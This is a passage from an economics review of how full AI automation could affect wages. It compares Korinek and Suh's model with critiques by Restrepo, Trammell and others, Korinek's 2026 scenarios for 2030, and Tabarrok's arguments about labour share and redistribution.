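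At first, people keep doing these tasks, and each new chip earns as much as the worker it replaces. As chips accumulate, displaced workers move into other tasks and wages fall. Once no workers are left in the newly automated tasks, further chips displace nobody but still raise output, so wages begin to rise again. The return on chips falls until it equals the return on other capital.

Scarce chips can therefore delay the fall in wages after AI becomes capable of the work, and chip owners earn unusually high returns in the meantime. Korinek and Suh think this period could be long but don't expect it to be permanent. In September 2024, when a leading Nvidia chip cost around $60,000, Korinek was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years.

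## How economists responded and where they disagree

In March 2024, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of Korinek and Suh's paper with the question "The best paper on these topics so far?" Since then, other writers have mostly cited the paper or borrowed its scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it, as does *GATE* (2025), a model of growth under AI automation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the baseline AGI scenario as one of five paths for world output. Nottingham writes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the scenario's wage chart inspired the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI.

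Direct criticism is rarer. Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the survey of growth models, makes the most specific criticism, which concerns how far wages would fall. The other work below is relevant to the paper's claims but was not written in response to it.

### Are workers poorer after full automation?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing. Labour's share of income then tends to zero, but total wages never fall below those of an economy without AI.

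The proof starts by moving 1 percent of workers, with the usual mix of skills, into a zone without AI, where they work as people did before. Production has constant returns to scale, so 1 percent of the inputs make 1 percent of the output, and the group produces 1 percent of the old wage total. The rest of the economy loses their labour, which is worth 1 percent of the current wage total. The move can't raise total output, because a competitive economy already uses its resources efficiently. The current wage total must therefore be at least as high as the old one.

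Restrepo's result is compatible with a wage collapse, because he and Korinek and Suh compare wages with different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AI has no computation at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.50 without machines, 1.40 at the start of the simulations and 0.50 again after full automation. Restrepo's proof rules out a wage below the no-machine wage of 0.50. Korinek and Suh measure the fall from 1.40, which is high because today's workers have a lot of capital to work with.

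Wages can also end up above the floor in Restrepo's model, which they can't in the basic 2024 model. In the bakery, where each cake needs a day of mixing and a day of decorating, a baker without machines makes half a cake a day. Suppose one machine can replace a mixer, but it takes four to replace a decorator. A cake made entirely by machines then takes five machine-days. A baker who decorates saves four of those machine-days, and so earns four-fifths of a cake a day. If one machine could replace either worker, a cake would take two machine-days, and the baker would save one and earn half a cake, the same as without machines. Korinek and Suh assume that machines are equally good at everything they can do, so workers in their model gain nothing by specialising.

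Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that we can't determine from theory alone where wages will end up. Trammell attributes the low wage in Korinek and Suh's 2024 paper to one particular way of modeling machines and workers as perfect substitutes, and Korinek agreed in discussion that nothing in particular justifies that choice.

In Trammell's own example, some capital goes into robots that replace workers and some into equipment that both workers and robots use. If capital earns a third of income, wages don't change when a robot costs twice as much as the equipment each worker has today. If a robot costs half as much as that equipment, each worker ends up with a quarter as much equipment as today and wages fall by 37 percent. If it costs more than twice as much, wages rise, because firms don't buy robots until workers have more equipment than they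 do now.

Trammell's description of the method doesn't quite match the March 2024 text, which keeps σ fixed and raises the share of automated tasks. But the criticism still applies to the size of the fall in wages. Korinek and Suh treat all capital as a substitute for workers within tasks, so after full automation there is no separate equipment that makes workers more productive.

Restrepo's floor has a weakness too. The proof requires computation and human skill to be the only scarce inputs, but people in a zone without AI would also need land, energy and tools. If machines produce more when run by AI than by people, firms using AI may outbid these people for capital and leave them with only what they can make by hand. This doesn't contradict the proof, since the workers in Restrepo's starting economy have no machines either, but it shows that the floor might be very low.

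In Korinek and Suh's extension with a fixed factor, wages can collapse when land or minerals are scarce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same argument and adds that ordinary machinery could be the scarce input in the short run, if AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need. Restrepo answers that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. That would help people who own land, but not those who have only their labour.

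In their published *Discussion* of the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers their marginal product.

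Restrepo's account of the transition is closer to the 2024 paper. If computation is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worth the cost, and total wages rise smoothly. If computation is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Wages then jump up or down, and automating the last task of a skill always cuts the pay of the people who have it, because they are no longer the only ones who can do that work. Korinek and Suh's labour-scarce region matches this second case, since capital there is cheaper than labour for every task that can be automated.

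So economists disagree less about theory than it seems. They disagree mostly about how much harder some tasks are to automate than others, and about whether land, energy and ordinary equipment will stay cheap enough for people to use.

### Do new tasks keep arising?

The best evidence for Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that the economy keeps creating work for people is historical. According to Korinek and colleagues, they estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, and still made up for about half of the work that machines took over from 1987 to 2017.

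Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks, the small units of work that make up a job. History can't show whether they are right, because there have always been many atomistic tasks that machines could not do, and a new job could include some of them whether or not those tasks were new. The two views lead to different predictions only once machines can do nearly all atomistic tasks.

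Before then, the 2024 model may be too pessimistic, because it treats each task's importance as fixed. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend more on things such as healthcare, entertainment and education. If these involve more work that is hard to automate, demand would shift towards human workers even without new tasks. This would delay the fall in wages, but it wouldn't prevent it if machines could eventually do those tasks too.

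Restrepo's 2025 chapter moves much closer to Korinek and Suh on this point. It divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are possible bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. Machines eventually take over all the bottlenecks. People may keep some supplementary work for good, but their wages need not keep up with the economy, because firms would automate the work if wages exceeded the cost of the computation needed to replace them.

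The same limit applies to arguments from comparative advantage, the principle that people should specialise in whatever they are least bad at compared with machines. The forum post *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* points out that the principle can be used to work out who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid.

Korinek's 2026 model leaves the matter open by treating the rate of new task creation as an adjustable number. The mildest scenario has one new human task for every two that AI automates, the middle one has one for every four, and the most extreme has none. Measuring how long new kinds of work can be done only by people would be a good way to test the competing views. If machines could do new jobs as soon as those jobs appeared, the historical record would no longer be much reason to expect new work for people.

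### How fast is automation compared with investment?

If only humans can do some tasks, wages depend on whether people build capital quickly enough. The September 2026 paper by Korinek, now at Anthropic, with Charles Jones and three others studies this over a much shorter period than the 2024 paper, from 2026 to 2030. In its model, AI can take over only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. Workers who lose these jobs have to search for others, so the model includes unemployment.

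The three scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The results below are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
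| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, wages for work such as construction and nursing assistance rise by a third, because the economy is much bigger and AI can't do these jobs. The 11.5 percent loss for cognitive workers depends heavily on how slowly their wages adjust, and there is no agreed estimate of that speed. If wages adjusted immediately, as they do in the 2024 paper, cognitive pay would be 42 percent lower than it would be without AI, with almost no extra unemployment.

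The supply of capital matters just as much. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in its rental price, which puts the average wage in the extreme scenario 9.7 percent above its no-AI path. If the stock rises by only 1 percent, the wage ends up 9.2 percent below that path. If investors supply any amount of capital at the old return, it ends up 30 percent above. This is the same race between automation and capital accumulation as in the 2024 paper, though AI does the same share of the work in all three cases.

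The last case reflects a standard result that Korinek and colleagues take from Caselli and Manning: technology can't lower the average wage if investment always brings the return on capital back to its old level. The wage collapse in the 2024 paper is consistent with this result because investment no longer lowers the return on capital after full automation.

A rough conversion puts the extreme scenario short of that point. Nine-tenths of its AI use replaces workers, so AI takes over about 27 percent of the work people do today. In the 2024 model, this would raise the share of automated tasks from 61 to about 71 percent, and the labour-abundant region begins at 82 percent even if the capital stock doesn't grow. If capital grows by 56 percent, as in the extreme scenario, the 2024 formula gives a wage 25 percent above its starting level. If capital doesn't grow, the wage is 21 percent below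 that level. Rising average wages in 2030 are therefore what the 2024 model would predict at that stage of automation if investment kept up.

The 2026 paper therefore neither confirms nor refutes the collapse. It stops in 2030 and assumes that AI cannot do any physical work, so many tasks always remain that only people can do. Korinek and colleagues say they stop there largely because they leave out advances in robotics. A test of the collapse would have to include capable robots and continue until little work remained that only people could do.

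Current data can't identify the right scenario either. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as "relatively muted", with mixed evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is compatible with both small effects from AI and the early stage of a large change. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect about 14 percent of work and that people use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027.

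The best argument that automation will be slow is its cost. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. They also warn that improvement in chips is slowing. Expensive computation would give other capital time to grow, which is good for wages in Korinek and Suh's model. The clearest sign that automation was outpacing capital accumulation would be a rising return on capital together with a falling average wage, including in jobs that AI can't do.

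### Does a falling labour share mean falling pay?

The economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes for Marginal Revolution, argues in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) that people worry too much about the labour share, since a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth just as much. His clearest example comes from Korinek's 2026 paper. In its extreme scenario, labour gets 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI. That equals about 60 percent of the economy without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is what labour would have received anyway.

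Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, calculates how far labour's share of income could fall over ten years without making workers as a group worse off. The baseline is an economy that grows by 2 percent a year and pays labour 60 percent of its income. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, labour's share can fall to 45 percent, and with 10 percent growth it can fall to 28 percent. If the share fell to 22.9 percent with 10 percent growth, a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would make up the difference.

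Pay can rise while labour's share of output falls, but only if output grows faster than the share shrinks. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the wage stays at 0.50 however much output grows, so the labour share halves each time output doubles.

Tabarrok's case is stronger as an argument that society could afford to compensate workers. After ten years of 18 percent annual growth, labour would need about 14 percent of output to match its income without AI. If its share were only 3 percent, a transfer of 11 percent of GDP would make up the difference, and the percentage needed would keep falling as the economy grew.

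Korinek and colleagues doubt that such transfers would happen without deliberate policy. In their extreme scenario, restoring the income of cognitive workers alone would cost about 9 percent of GDP, and they know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change. Tabarrok replies that much of the adjustment can happen as older workers retire and young people choose other careers. Governments could also tax consumption instead of wages, and they can act quickly, as in 2020, when American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP.

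That example was temporary and less than a third of the size needed. The tax change would also help workers less as wages shrank, because workers whose combined wages are 3 percent of national income can't get much relief from lower taxes on those wages. At that point, they would need direct payments or a share of capital.

Aggregate figures can also obscure who loses. In the extreme scenario, the combined pay of cognitive workers falls by 31 percent even though total labour income hardly changes. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* describes a different case, in which labour income collapses because few human jobs are left, while average pay in those jobs holds up. Neither the labour share nor the average wage of people in work would show how people without jobs were living.
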